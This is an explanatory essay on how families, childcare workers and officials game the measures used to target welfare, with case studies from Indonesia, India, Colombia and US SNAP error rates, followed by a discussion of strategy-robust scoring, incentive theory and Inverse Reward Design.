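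The researchers then checked sales figures from a firm that covers 85 to 90% of the market for large flat-screen televisions and found no fall in the provinces where the census had asked about them. They calculate that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership was a change in what people told interviewers. Indonesian shops sold about 190,000 of these televisions a month, and a real fall of 1.7 points across the whole country would have meant about 1.2 million fewer sets. By this rough calculation, sales would have had to stop almost completely between the end of the census and the survey. The number of active SIM cards didn't fall either, although that estimate is less precise.

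These families misled a survey that had nothing to do with benefits. Indonesia calculates its poverty rate from that survey, so asking about possessions to select families for benefits can also distort the figures officials use to judge whether poverty is falling. The experiment doesn't show how many families lied in the census, because census interviewers asked about televisions in only some provinces, which left no comparison group.

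The reassuring result on purchases may also depend on the formula being secret. The questionnaire covered 34 housing traits and possessions, and no family could work out what owning a television would cost it. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that a family that fully understood the formula would face the equivalent of a 15% tax on its consumption. Families who knew that might well buy less, and forgoing some purchases, such as a better toilet, could affect their children's health.

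### India's missing thin children

Workers at India's 1.4 million government childcare centres, called anganwadis, weigh and measure the children who attend and enter the results in an app, the Poshan Tracker. Separate teams visit a sample of homes for India's National Family Health Survey. The survey figures below and the tracker's figures for June 2026 come from *India's Rank in Global Hunger Index* (2026), an answer to parliament from the Ministry of Women and Child Development. The earlier tracker figures come from The Wire, another of the ministry's answers, the ministry's *Child Malnutrition* (2025) and Lokmat Times (2025).

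| Source | Date | Stunted | Underweight | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2019–21 | 35.5% | 32.1% | 19.3% |
| Survey | 2023–24 | 29.3% | 31.8% | 19.0% |
| Tracker | September 2023 | 39% | 18% | 6% |
| Tracker | June 2024 | 36.5% | 16.4% | 6% |
| Tracker | June 2025 | 37.1% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Tracker | October 2025 | 33.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Tracker | June 2026 | 29.0% | 11.0% | 3.0% |

The survey found more than three times as much wasting as the tracker did. *NFHS-6 (2023–24)* (Consulate General of India, São Paulo, 2026) reports that 5.2% of children in the latest survey were *severely* wasted, more than the tracker's June 2026 figure for all wasting.

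The gap could have arisen without anyone lying. In a commentary reported by The Wire, Lindsay Jaacks, a nutrition researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and two colleagues compared the September 2023 figures with the 2019–21 survey. They pointed out that the survey was older and covered all children, while the tracker covers only those at the centres. They also thought that monthly monitoring might have improved the services.

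The newer survey rules out the first explanation. It found almost as much wasting as the previous survey, and its fieldwork ran from May 2023 to December 2024, according to NDTV, a period that includes both months of the tracker's figures, September 2023 and June 2024.

The children measured at the centres would have to differ enormously from the rest to explain the gap. In June 2024, workers measured 73.7 million of a projected 137.5 million children under five. If 6% of the measured children were wasted and the survey's 19% is right for the whole country, 34% of the unmeasured children must have been wasted. By the same arithmetic, only 21% of the unmeasured children would have been stunted, compared with 36.5% of those at the centres. So the unmeasured children would have to be much taller for their age and yet nearly six times as likely to be wasted, which is very hard to believe.

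Real progress can't explain much of it either. The survey shows a fall in stunting but almost no change in wasting or underweight. The tracker's stunting rate fell by eight points between June 2025 and June 2026. Children rarely make up lost height that quickly, and most of those under five in 2026 had already been under five a year earlier. Some of the fall may have come from workers measuring different children or measuring more accurately.

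Careless measurement probably explains part of the gap. If a worker records a girl as shorter than she is, she looks more stunted but less thin for her height. That would fit the tracker's figures for 2024, which had more stunting and less wasting than the survey. But the tracker also had only about half the survey's rate of underweight, which depends on a child's weight and age, not her height. Recording children as younger than they are would reduce underweight, but it would also reduce stunting. The recorded weights are therefore probably too high. This could happen if workers weigh children in their clothes, guess, or don't set the scale to zero.

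Some workers may also enter a healthy weight on purpose, since recording a malnourished child leads to extra visits and perhaps awkward questions from a supervisor. But severely malnourished children are entitled to an extra ration, which gives families, and any worker who diverts food, a reason to report more malnutrition. The figures are good evidence that many entries are wrong, but they don't show that workers falsified them.

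Whatever their cause, the mistakes could harm children. Workers measured about 70 million children in June 2025 and recorded around 3.8 million as wasted. At the survey's rate, 13.3 million would have been wasted. If that rate holds for children at the centres, workers recorded 9.5 million wasted children as not wasted, and a worker who trusts the app has no reason to give those children extra attention.

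The government's use of the numbers makes this worse. In its August 2026 answer, the Ministry of Women and Child Development put the tracker's figures in the last row of a table of survey results and presented the table as evidence of improvement. A reader going down the column would think that wasting had fallen from 19% to 3% in about two years, but most of that fall comes from the change in measure.

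### Paying workers for heavier children

If workers misreport children's weights even when little depends on them, paying workers for better weights seems likely to encourage cheating. The economists Prakarsh Singh and William Masters tested such payments in two trials with anganwadi workers in the Indian city of Chandigarh.

The first study, published in 2017, covered 160 centres and more than 4,000 children. Some workers received bonuses that depended on the children's nutritional status, some received a fixed bonus, and a control group received only their salaries. Mothers in all three groups received information about nutrition. Over three months, the performance bonuses cut the share of underweight children by about five percentage points. The fixed bonus was cheaper, but its effects were smaller and less certain, especially for children near the cut-offs for malnutrition.

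A second round of bonuses brought further gains in weight. After the payments stopped, the weights of the two groups moved in parallel again, so the children in the bonus group kept roughly what they had gained but stopped pulling ahead.

Singh and Masters's second trial, published in 2020, compared two ways of dividing a prize among 85 workers who looked after about 2,000 children. In one group, the worker whose children improved most won the whole prize. In the other, each worker's share depended on how much the children in her care had improved. Sharing the prize led to a lower underweight rate than the winner-take-all contest did. The difference was 4.3 percentage points at three months, when the workers were paid, and 5.9 points at six months, after the bonuses had ended. The researchers attribute it to the lower-ranked workers, who had little reason to try when only the winner got anything.

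Other evidence from the first trial suggests that children really ate more. Workers talked to mothers more, and mothers reported giving their children food with more calories. Children's height also improved by about a centimetre in three months, which is harder to explain. That is a lot for children of this age, who usually grow less than two centimetres in that time, so measurement error may have played some part.

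A bonus for weight could still have done harm that these trials weren't designed to detect. For example, a worker could spend less time on play and teaching to feed the children more. The trials were also small enough for researchers to monitor the measurements. If a ministry paid the same bonus at 1.4 million centres and relied on what workers typed into an app, it would be basing bonuses on numbers that already look wrong.

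### Colombia's officials learn the formula

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring households from 0 to 100 using a door-to-door questionnaire about housing, utilities, education and family members. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the score, but each municipality ran its own interviews and entered its own data.

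Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, many people thought being interviewed was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. The increase was not necessarily corrupt, since a mayor could interview more families before an election and still record their answers honestly.

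Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just under the cut-off than just over it, and the gap grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover found no such gap in household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where nobody gained from a low score. They also checked whether the gap arose because officials had started interviewing poorer neighbourhoods, and found that the balance between richer and poorer neighbourhoods had barely changed.

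The researchers then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so cheats had usually altered the answers to produce a passing score. The researchers therefore looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers gave identical results on all four parts of the score, and flagged the municipalities and months with the most repetition. This identified about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% of people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

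One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker had handled every form. No family could have arranged this, although families can hide a television, and there were stories of parents in Colombia borrowing children for the interview.

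In the published version of their paper, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the jump at the cut-off corrupt behaviour. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that officials were buying votes. Mayors couldn't stand for immediate re-election, but they could help their party or prepare to run for another office. The evidence that local newspapers and community groups reduced the cheating is weaker. None of this shows who changed a particular form, but the identical answers are far better evidence of fraud than India's low wasting rates.

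The number of people who wrongly got insurance is uncertain. If about half of the 415,000 would have qualified anyway, as in the 1993 survey, then about 195,000 people should not have been below the cut-off. That estimate leaves out people whose false answers were varied enough to avoid notice. The harm also depends on who those people were. Someone at the cut-off lived on about $49 a month, after adjusting for local prices, compared with $36 for people with scores of 25 or less and $682 for those above 75. Lowering a family's score from 49 to 46 therefore did much less damage than lowering one from 80, but counting both as inclusion errors hides that difference.

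### American states and their error rates

Officials can also manipulate the figure that higher levels of government use to check their work. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food, and about two in five of the people it supports are children. States decide who qualifies, while the federal government has traditionally paid the whole cost of the benefits. Each state reviews a random sample of its cases and reports

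payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ benefits paid.

Federal reviewers then check some of the same cases. For years, the government paid bonuses to states with low error rates and penalised those whose rates stayed high.

In April 2017, the US Justice Department announced that Virginia would pay about $7.1 million and Wisconsin nearly $7 million to settle claims that they had reported falsely low error rates. Alaska agreed to pay nearly $2.5 million that September. All three had used the same consultant, who, according to the department, advised reviewers to scrutinize cases with errors more closely to reduce or remove the errors. This biases the rate downward even if every correction is right. Reviewers sometimes record errors that aren't there and sometimes miss real ones. If they recheck only the cases with recorded errors, they will remove the false errors and leave the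 missed ones in place.

The problem went well beyond those three states. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, found problems with the data from 42 of 53 state agencies and did not publish a national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate rose from 3.66% in 2014 to 6.30% in 2017, after the department tightened the reviews. Some of that increase may have been real, but much of it probably came from errors that the states had previously kept out of the figures. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018.

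In July 2025, Congress passed a law that ties far more money to states' error rates. From October 2027, those rates will determine what share of the cost of benefits each state has to pay.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Under 6% | 0% |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state that distributes $1 billion a year would save $50 million by lowering its rate from 8.2% to 7.9%. The old bonuses totaled $48 million a year for the whole country. The saving gives states a reason to hire better staff and fix computer systems, as supporters of the law want. It also gives them a reason to pressure the people who review the sample. If a state reviews 1,000 cases of $300 each and has an error rate of 8.2%, dropping three cases in which the whole payment was a mistake would bring the rate below 8%.

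Even an honest state could respond in ways that hurt children. A family that officials wrongly turn away receives no payment, so the refusal doesn't count as a payment error. States measure wrongful refusals separately, but these don't affect the share of costs a state pays. A state can therefore lower its error rate, and with it its bill, by demanding more documents and more frequent interviews. These demands may prevent some mistaken payments, but they also drive away eligible parents who miss an appointment. Families with irregular earnings are the most likely to suffer, because their benefits are the hardest to calculate correctly.

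The law also lets states with an error rate above about 13.3% in 2025 or 2026 start paying a year or two later, so a state at 12% would have gained by making more mistakes. The cost-sharing hasn't begun, and there is no proof yet that any state has responded in these ways. Federal checks are stricter than they were before 2015, but states distorted their error rates when much less money depended on them.

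### Where the gaming was

| Measure | Who may have changed it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Children's weight in Brazil | Mothers | Slightly slower growth, for unknown reasons |
| Televisions in Indonesia | Families | False reporting that faded, with no loss of real televisions |
| Weight and height in India's tracker | Childcare workers | Many wrong entries, but no proof of intent |
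| Weight under bonuses in Chandigarh | Childcare workers | Mostly real gains |
| Poverty scores in Colombia | Local officials | Large-scale falsification |
| Food-benefit error rates in the US | State officials | Biased reviews, which led to settlements |

The clearest and largest cases here involve officials, although programmes usually worry most about dishonest families. An official with the formula and access to the data can change thousands of forms in an afternoon, while a family can change only its own answers and may not know which ones matter. Keeping the formula secret from the public would not have helped Colombia, where the government gave it to the people who entered the data. Secrecy also keeps a mother from showing officials that her score is wrong, because she doesn't know how they calculated it.

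Families and workers mostly did not change their real behaviour in the ways that had been feared. Indonesian families kept buying televisions, and workers in Chandigarh seem to have earned their bonuses largely by getting children to eat more. Brazil is the possible exception, and the response feared there would have hurt children most directly. Altering a form is much easier than giving up a television or underfeeding a child, so a programme with limited money for checks would do better to spend it on checking the people who handle the forms.

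## Training a score that expects people to respond

A ministry that knows people will change their answers usually keeps the formula secret, and every few years it collects new data and refits it. It could instead predict how people will respond to each possible formula and choose the one that will do best after they respond.

### Secrecy and retraining

Keeping a formula secret can work until people learn it, but the failure may come without warning. Officials can leak the formula, as happened in Colombia, and outsiders can learn a lot about it by watching who gets accepted. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) repeats a Bloomberg story about a scam artist who targeted a phone-based lender in Africa. The scam artist used 30 SIM cards to generate data, worked out over several months how the lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

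Retraining has a different weakness, since it responds to the last round of gaming. Suppose families learn to hide their phones. In the next survey, phone ownership will appear to be a poor predictor of poverty, so the new formula will give it almost no weight. Families then stop hiding their phones, phone ownership becomes informative again, and the next retraining restores the old weight.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three traits. The first was the best predictor and also the easiest to change. Every change was ten times as hard for a random half of the people as for the other half.

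| Rule | Squared error on the data used to fit it | Squared error once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | 1.89 | 1,488 |

After a thousand rounds the rules were still alternating. Each one looked good on the data used to fit it, so a ministry that tested its formula only on the latest survey wouldn't notice the problem. The researchers picked these numbers to show how much damage gaming can do, and in milder cases retraining settles on one rule.

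### Two theories of rules that change behaviour

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats selection as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" then changes his traits if being accepted is worth more than the change costs. Its example is a school that selects children by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents buy books no one reads to get their children in. Suppose a book costs $1, a place is worth $50 to any family, and the school wants children whose parents would own more than 100 books anyway. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with more than 50 books will get in, because buying the rest costs less than $50. If it sets the bar at 150, only families with more than 100 will. The school gets the children it wanted, but a family with 120 books has to buy 30 it has no use for. Hardt and colleagues found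 efficient methods for choosing a rule when costs have a simple structure like this one. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no fast method exists unless P = NP.

Performative prediction is a broader theory, covering any prediction that affects what it predicts. Imagine a clinic that feeds a child if her predicted risk of malnutrition is at least one half, and suppose that feeding always works and that she becomes malnourished without it. If the model predicts 1, she gets food and stays well. Retraining on that result gives a prediction of 0, so she gets no food and becomes malnourished, and the next prediction is 1 again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use an example with this structure to show that retraining can cycle forever. They prove that, under some conditions on the loss function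 (the formula for how bad each error is), retraining converges if

ε < γ ÷ L,

where ε is how far the data move when the rule changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and L is how quickly its slope can change. In plain terms, people must not respond too strongly.

Where retraining converges, it reaches a *stable* rule, which is the best fit to the data it produces. Another rule might still predict better once people had responded to it. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which the stable rule is close to the one that predicts best after people respond, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart. Neither is necessarily good for children. In the clinic example, always predicting 1 would keep the girl fed every year, but it would do terribly on squared error.

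### What it costs to change a trait

Björkegren and colleagues turned these ideas into a method for setting the weights in a score. Suppose a person's natural value on some trait is x, each unit of the trait adds β to her score, and she receives a benefit equal to the score. If she moves to x′, her payoff from that trait is

βx′ − ½c(x′ − x)²,

where c is her cost of changing it. She keeps going until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at x′ = x + β ÷ c. With a weight of 2 and a cost of 0.5, she moves by 4. With the same weight and a cost of 20, she moves by only 0.1. For several traits at once, the formula becomes x + C⁻¹β, where β is the list of weights and C is a table of costs that can also record whether changing one trait makes another easier to change.

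Ordinary regression chooses the constant α and the weights β to minimize the average of

(y − α − βx)²,

where y is the label. A strategy-robust rule minimizes the average of

(y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))²,

which is the error after people have moved.

If everyone shifts by the same amount, the constant can offset the shift. A cash programme might give a family 2 points for each day in the past month when it didn't have enough food. Officials can't check the answers, so families can exaggerate, and c reflects how much lying bothers or frightens them.

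| Family | True days | Score from true days | Score if every family's cost is 0.5 | Family's own cost | Score at its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 10 | 20 | 28 | 4 | 21 |
| Malik | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Raza | 6 | 12 | 20 | 0.25 | 28 |

When all three families have a cost of 0.5, each adds four days, and subtracting 8 points from everyone recovers the true scores. When their costs differ, the ranking reverses, and the Khans, who are the hungriest and most honest, come last. Subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the correction would have to differ between families whose answers look alike.

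Lowering the weight helps. At a weight of 1, the Khans score 10.25 and the other two families score 10. At a weight of 0.5, all three are in the right order. Gaming adds β² ÷ c to a family's score, so halving the weight cuts that amount to a quarter, while the real differences between families only halve. But true hunger also counts for less, and the formula has to rely more on other traits.

In the simulation with three traits, the strategy-robust rule cut the weight on the easily changed trait from 3.01 to 0.29 and raised the weight on a harder-to-change trait from 0.10 to 0.50. Its error on the original data was 7.27, far worse than ordinary regression's 0.25. Once each rule was in force, the strategy-robust rule's error was 6.86, compared with 4,198 for ordinary regression.

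The method doesn't always reduce the weight on traits that are easy to change. If the neediest people find a trait easiest to change, their response reveals their need, and the weight may go up. A programme that makes people queue for hours relies on the same effect if poor people lose less by queueing.

A ministry that chooses a rule like this also has to stick with it. Low weights discourage gaming, so new data will make the trait look more reliable than its weight implies. The best response to such data would be to put more weight on the trait, as Frankel and Kartik point out in their slides *Improving Information*, but doing so would bring the gaming back.

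### The experiment in Kenya

To test the method, Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. Each installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made. In some weeks, participants got the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved.

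In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The size of the response was used to estimate the cost of changing that behaviour. The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so by the formula above, a reward of one cent each would produce about 29 extra texts a week but two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

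The researchers then fitted ordinary and strategy-robust rules to predict traits such as income, intelligence and marital status. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Some learned only which trait the app was predicting. Others also saw the weights and got a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical difference, in dollars, between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual traits.

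| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the ordinary rules hidden, disclosing them raised error by 23%, and replacing them with disclosed robust rules raised it by 9.3%. The robust rules did about 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden. The online appendix to the final version, dated August 2026 (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), reports the same error figures.

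The evidence for the robust rules' advantage under disclosure is firmer than the evidence for the 23% loss from disclosure. Some participants had earlier received rewards for the same behaviours that a rule used, so the appendix repeats the comparison without those participants. The disclosed robust rules still had a lower error than the disclosed ordinary ones ($4.11 against $4.68). But the hidden ordinary rules now had an error of $5.12, which is worse than when they were disclosed. That figure is imprecise, but it casts some doubt on the 23% loss. The researchers had also favoured traits for which the two methods gave different rules, so the average gain for other traits may be smaller. For income alone, the difference between the disclosed rules was not statistically significant.

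Phone use was also a poor guide to the traits, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. For a trait that hard to predict, paying everyone the average would give an error only about 1% higher than the hidden rule's, so a rule whose error rose even 9% when it was disclosed would be worse than no rule. By contrast, a poverty score that explains half of the variation in consumption has an error about 29% lower than if it gave every household the same prediction. A 23% rise in that error would erase over half of the advantage, and a 9.3% rise would erase less than a quarter.

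For a while, retraining did better here than in the invented example. When the researchers simulated it with the costs they had estimated, it came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, the retrained rule ended up less accurate than one that was never retrained.

### Should a programme publish its formula?

The experiment gives some support for keeping the weights secret. When participants saw the weights, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction. When they didn't, only 39% were, so people who tried to guess what the app rewarded mostly guessed wrong. Uncertainty can also discourage gaming, because a cautious person won't put much effort into changing a trait that may not count. A ministry running an emergency payment once, with no time to estimate how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, could reasonably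 keep its weights secret for a few weeks.

But participants in Nairobi had a week to respond, and a national programme runs for years. When the formula gets out, it probably won't reach everyone at once. A mother whose cousin works at the registration office learns it before a mother who knows nobody there. In the model, that is the damaging case, because the ranking stays the same if everyone responds alike but changes if only the well connected respond. Publishing the formula at least gives the other mother the same information and lets her find mistakes in her own score. Some laws require an explanation anyway, such as the European Union's data protection rules, which entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of automated systems.

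For a long-running programme, it seems better to publish the formula and choose its weights assuming people will read it. Losing perhaps a tenth of the accuracy matters, but a ministry that relies on secrecy risks a larger loss at a time it doesn't choose.

### From phone calls to a child's weight

In Kenya, the person who sent the extra texts also got the money. If a parent keeps a child thin to qualify for cash, the parent gets the money but the child suffers most of the harm. Suppose the weight on thinness is 2 and the parent personally loses ½ × 0.5 × x² by making the child x units thinner. The parent then makes the child 4 units thinner, gaining 8 and losing 4. If the coefficient is 5 rather than 0.5 once the harm to the child is included, the family as a whole loses ½ × 5 × 4² = 40 for a payment of 8. Underfeeding a child also saves money on food, so for a desperate family it may be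 among the cheapest responses available.

The strategy-robust formula doesn't count this harm because it minimizes only prediction error. If every mother held her child back by the same 200 g, the constant would absorb the shift and the rule would appear to work perfectly. Björkegren and colleagues' appendix illustrates how, when everyone can game equally well, accuracy stays the same as gaming gets easier, but people waste more and more effort on it. With phones, the waste is some pointless texts. A children's programme would have to add the harm to the formula as a separate term, or not pay for thinness at all. It could treat a thin child with therapeutic food without letting her weight affect the family's cash. The Brazilian evidence on whether mothers respond this way is weak, but separating treatment from cash has little downside.

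Researchers also shouldn't repeat the Kenyan experiment with children, because that would mean paying parents to make a child lose weight to see how easily they do it. Even in the phone study, the researchers avoided outcomes that might encourage unhealthy behaviour, such as gambling. Asking people is safer. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 respondents, mostly online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with how hard each behaviour was to change in the experiment. Yet in simulations of the disclosed income rule, using these guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the experimental measurements did. For the intelligence rule, the guesses made almost no difference. Nurses and mothers could probably say which of a child's measurements are easy to change, and how, without an experiment.

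Some responses are real improvements, and a programme for children has to account for them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, notes that an exam may lead students to study, but it leaves such cases out of its model.

| What the rule rewards | A cheap response | Effect on the child | What to do with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting no television | Hide it | None directly, but another child may lose a place | Lower it, or check more homes |
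| Having no toilet | Put off building one | More illness | Lower it further |
| A thin child | Enter a false weight, or feed her less | None directly, or serious harm | Zero for cash |
| Vaccination | Take her to the clinic | Better protection | Keep or raise it |

A formula based only on how easily people change a trait would lower the weight on vaccination, just as it would for the hidden television. The designer also has to determine whether the response changes the child's life or only the record of it, and the cost table C doesn't contain that information.

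*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that research on strategic classification has neglected the risk of an audit as a way to discourage lying. Audits work well when a score counts televisions, because a family that can't hide its television can do little else to improve its score except sell it. Auditing a child's weight could backfire. If a clinic makes false entries impossible but still pays for low readings, the only way left to get the payment is to have a thin child, so the clinic has to end the payment before making the checks stricter.

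The method also assumes that people change their own traits. Moving weight from one answer to another won't stop officials from falsifying the forms, as they did in Colombia. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites research by Niehaus and colleagues finding that, where officials are corruptible, adding poverty indicators can make selection worse because eligibility becomes harder to verify. A shorter form that an outsider can check may do more good than a robust set of weights.

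### Who bears the burden

Strategy-robust weights tend to favour traits that are hard to change, such as where a family lives or how long the head of the household went to school. These traits also change little when a family suddenly becomes poor. In the simplified poverty formula from earlier, owning a phone adds 0.30 to log consumption. Suppose the designers halve that weight because phones are easy to hide, and a family sells its phone after the father loses his job. Its predicted consumption falls by 14%, compared with 26% under the old weight, even though the family may have lost half its income. The cement floor and the father's schooling, left over from better years, now do more to keep the score above the cut-off.

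Children therefore lose out if their families have recently become poor or if their need shows up mainly in things that other people could fake. Honest families benefit because their neighbours' exaggeration lowers their ranking less, but their own true answers also count for less. One objection to Allegheny County's risk score was that parents can do little about traits such as their schooling. Some of the hardest traits to change, such as ethnicity or nationality, are also ones a programme should not use against anyone. A designer can partly offset these problems by letting families report a recent job loss, illness or failed harvest and sending someone to check. This costs more than adjusting a weight, but it gives newly poor families a way to qualify that doesn't depend on the floor of their house.

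## Designing an objective that tolerates a faulty measure

Designers can make a score harder to game by choosing weights on the assumption that families will respond to it, but the score still leaves out much of a child's life. They can also combine it with other measures, treat the written rule as a rough guide to the goal, select less strictly, or help more children without selecting at all.

### Admitting on any measure or requiring all of them

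WHO's rule for severe malnutrition admits a child who meets any one of its criteria, but a programme could instead require a child to meet all of them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 children are in need, and each of two measures selects 60% of those 200 and 10% of the other 800, with independent errors.

| Rule | In need, selected | Not in need, selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
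| One measure | 120 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| Either measure | 168 | 152 | 16% | 48% |
| Both measures | 72 | 8 | 64% | 10% |

Admitting a child on either measure makes sense for treatment, because a child who misses out may die and a child who didn't need the food loses little. Requiring both measures makes more sense before an agency investigates a family, because the harm there comes from wrongly flagging a family. The "either" rule is easier to cheat, since a dishonest worker has to falsify only one reading, but requiring both means that one careless reading is enough to exclude a child in need.

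These figures depend on the two measures' errors being independent. If the second measure missed the same 80 children as the first, admitting children who qualify on either would still leave out all 80. A poverty score and a model of phone records both estimate household wealth, so both miss a hungry girl in a comfortable home, and a third estimate of household wealth wouldn't help.

A ministry can also set floors for things that must not fall. In the earlier example of a clinic with 100 staff hours, a target for growth checks alone eventually cut the value of the month's work from 9.9 to 4.6. If the ministry required at least 20 hours each for play sessions and visits to sick children, growth checks could take no more than 60 hours. The value would then be 10.1, slightly better than at the start. But staff can spend 20 hours in play sessions without playing with the children, and a floor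 protects only what the ministry thought to list. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) likewise argue in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints in AI training just move the difficulty from writing the objective to writing the constraints.

### Paying for the part of a job that someone can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what an employer should do when only some of a worker's tasks can be measured. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

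In their simplest model, a worker is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between two tasks. The employer can measure only one of the tasks, and the job is worth nothing if she neglects the other. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes an hour on it pay better, so she spends all her time on it. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure that task perfectly.

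Few jobs are that extreme. In a more general version, if the measure is accurate, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work displaces. Suppose an hour spent on feeding is worth 10 and an hour of play is worth 8. If each hour of feeding displaces half an hour of play, the bonus should be 6. If it displaces a full hour, the bonus should be 2. But if well-fed children are easier to play with, so that an hour of feeding adds a quarter of an hour of play, the bonus should be 12. Nobody can say what k was for the weight bonuses in Chandigarh, because the trials weren't designed to detect a loss of play or teaching.

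Firms seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the American electronics industry, where companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. This evidence is about how firms set pay and doesn't show that fixed salaries are better for children. Fixed salaries also don't address the problem of workers who rarely turn up.

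Holmstrom and Milgrom's other solution is to divide the tasks between workers. One worker could feed and weigh the children and earn a bonus for it, while another ran the play sessions on a fixed salary. A centre with only one worker can't do this.

### Treating the written rule as evidence

Designers usually write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI system should interpret the written objective in light of those situations, as evidence about what its designer wanted.

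"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes an objective that favours short routes and penalises crossing grass. The robot then meets lava, which the objective doesn't cover. If it follows the objective literally, it may go straight across the lava.

Under their method, the robot's software considers many possible goals and assumes that

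probability of the written objective, given a goal ∝ e^(β × V),

where V is how well the objective serves that goal in the situations the designer expected, and β is how good the designer is at writing objectives. There was no lava in those situations, so a goal that forbids lava fits the written objective just as well as one that ignores it. The software then picks the route that does best under the worst of the plausible goals, which means going round the lava.

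In simple simulated worlds this reliably kept the robot off the lava. It also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The software then had to rely on routes planned from those labels, which made it harder to infer what the objective rewarded and how uncertain that inference was.

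If a flood forces families out of their houses and into tents, a poverty formula will still produce a score for each family. But these families are unlike anyone in the original survey, and almost any weight on living in a tent would have fitted that survey equally well. The sensible response is to notice the difference and send someone to visit them.

Caution is harder to define for a benefits office than for a robot, which can usually stay where it is. Refusing a family leaves the children hungry, even though it may look like doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on which outcome they used as the reference point. When a child may be starving, the cautious choice is to feed her and check her eligibility afterwards.

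The method has two other weaknesses. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also can't be expected to work if the true goal isn't among the candidates. If every candidate concerns household consumption, the method can't infer that the programme was supposed to help a girl who eats last. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach by having designers write a separate objective for each setting and combining these objectives as evidence about a single goal. A ministry could similarly ask staff in cities, villages and camps to write their own rules, then look at where the rules differ.

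### Choosing when people disagree about the goal

Sometimes the uncertainty is about values, as with Zara and Bilal, where help could raise either Zara's score from 20 to 30 or Bilal's from 50 to 70. One way to decide is to calculate what fraction of the best possible gain each choice achieves under each welfare function that seems plausible, then pick the choice whose lowest fraction is highest.

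| Who gets the place | Adding scores | Adding logarithms | Counting only the worst-off child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Bilal | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| A draw that gives Zara a two-in-three chance | 67% | 94% | 67% |

If the designers consider only the first two functions, Bilal is a better choice than Zara, because he never scores below 83%. Adding the third makes Zara better than Bilal. With all three, the draw, which I scored by its average result, beats both. So this method doesn't settle the argument about values, because somebody still has to decide which functions are plausible, and one extreme function can change the answer.

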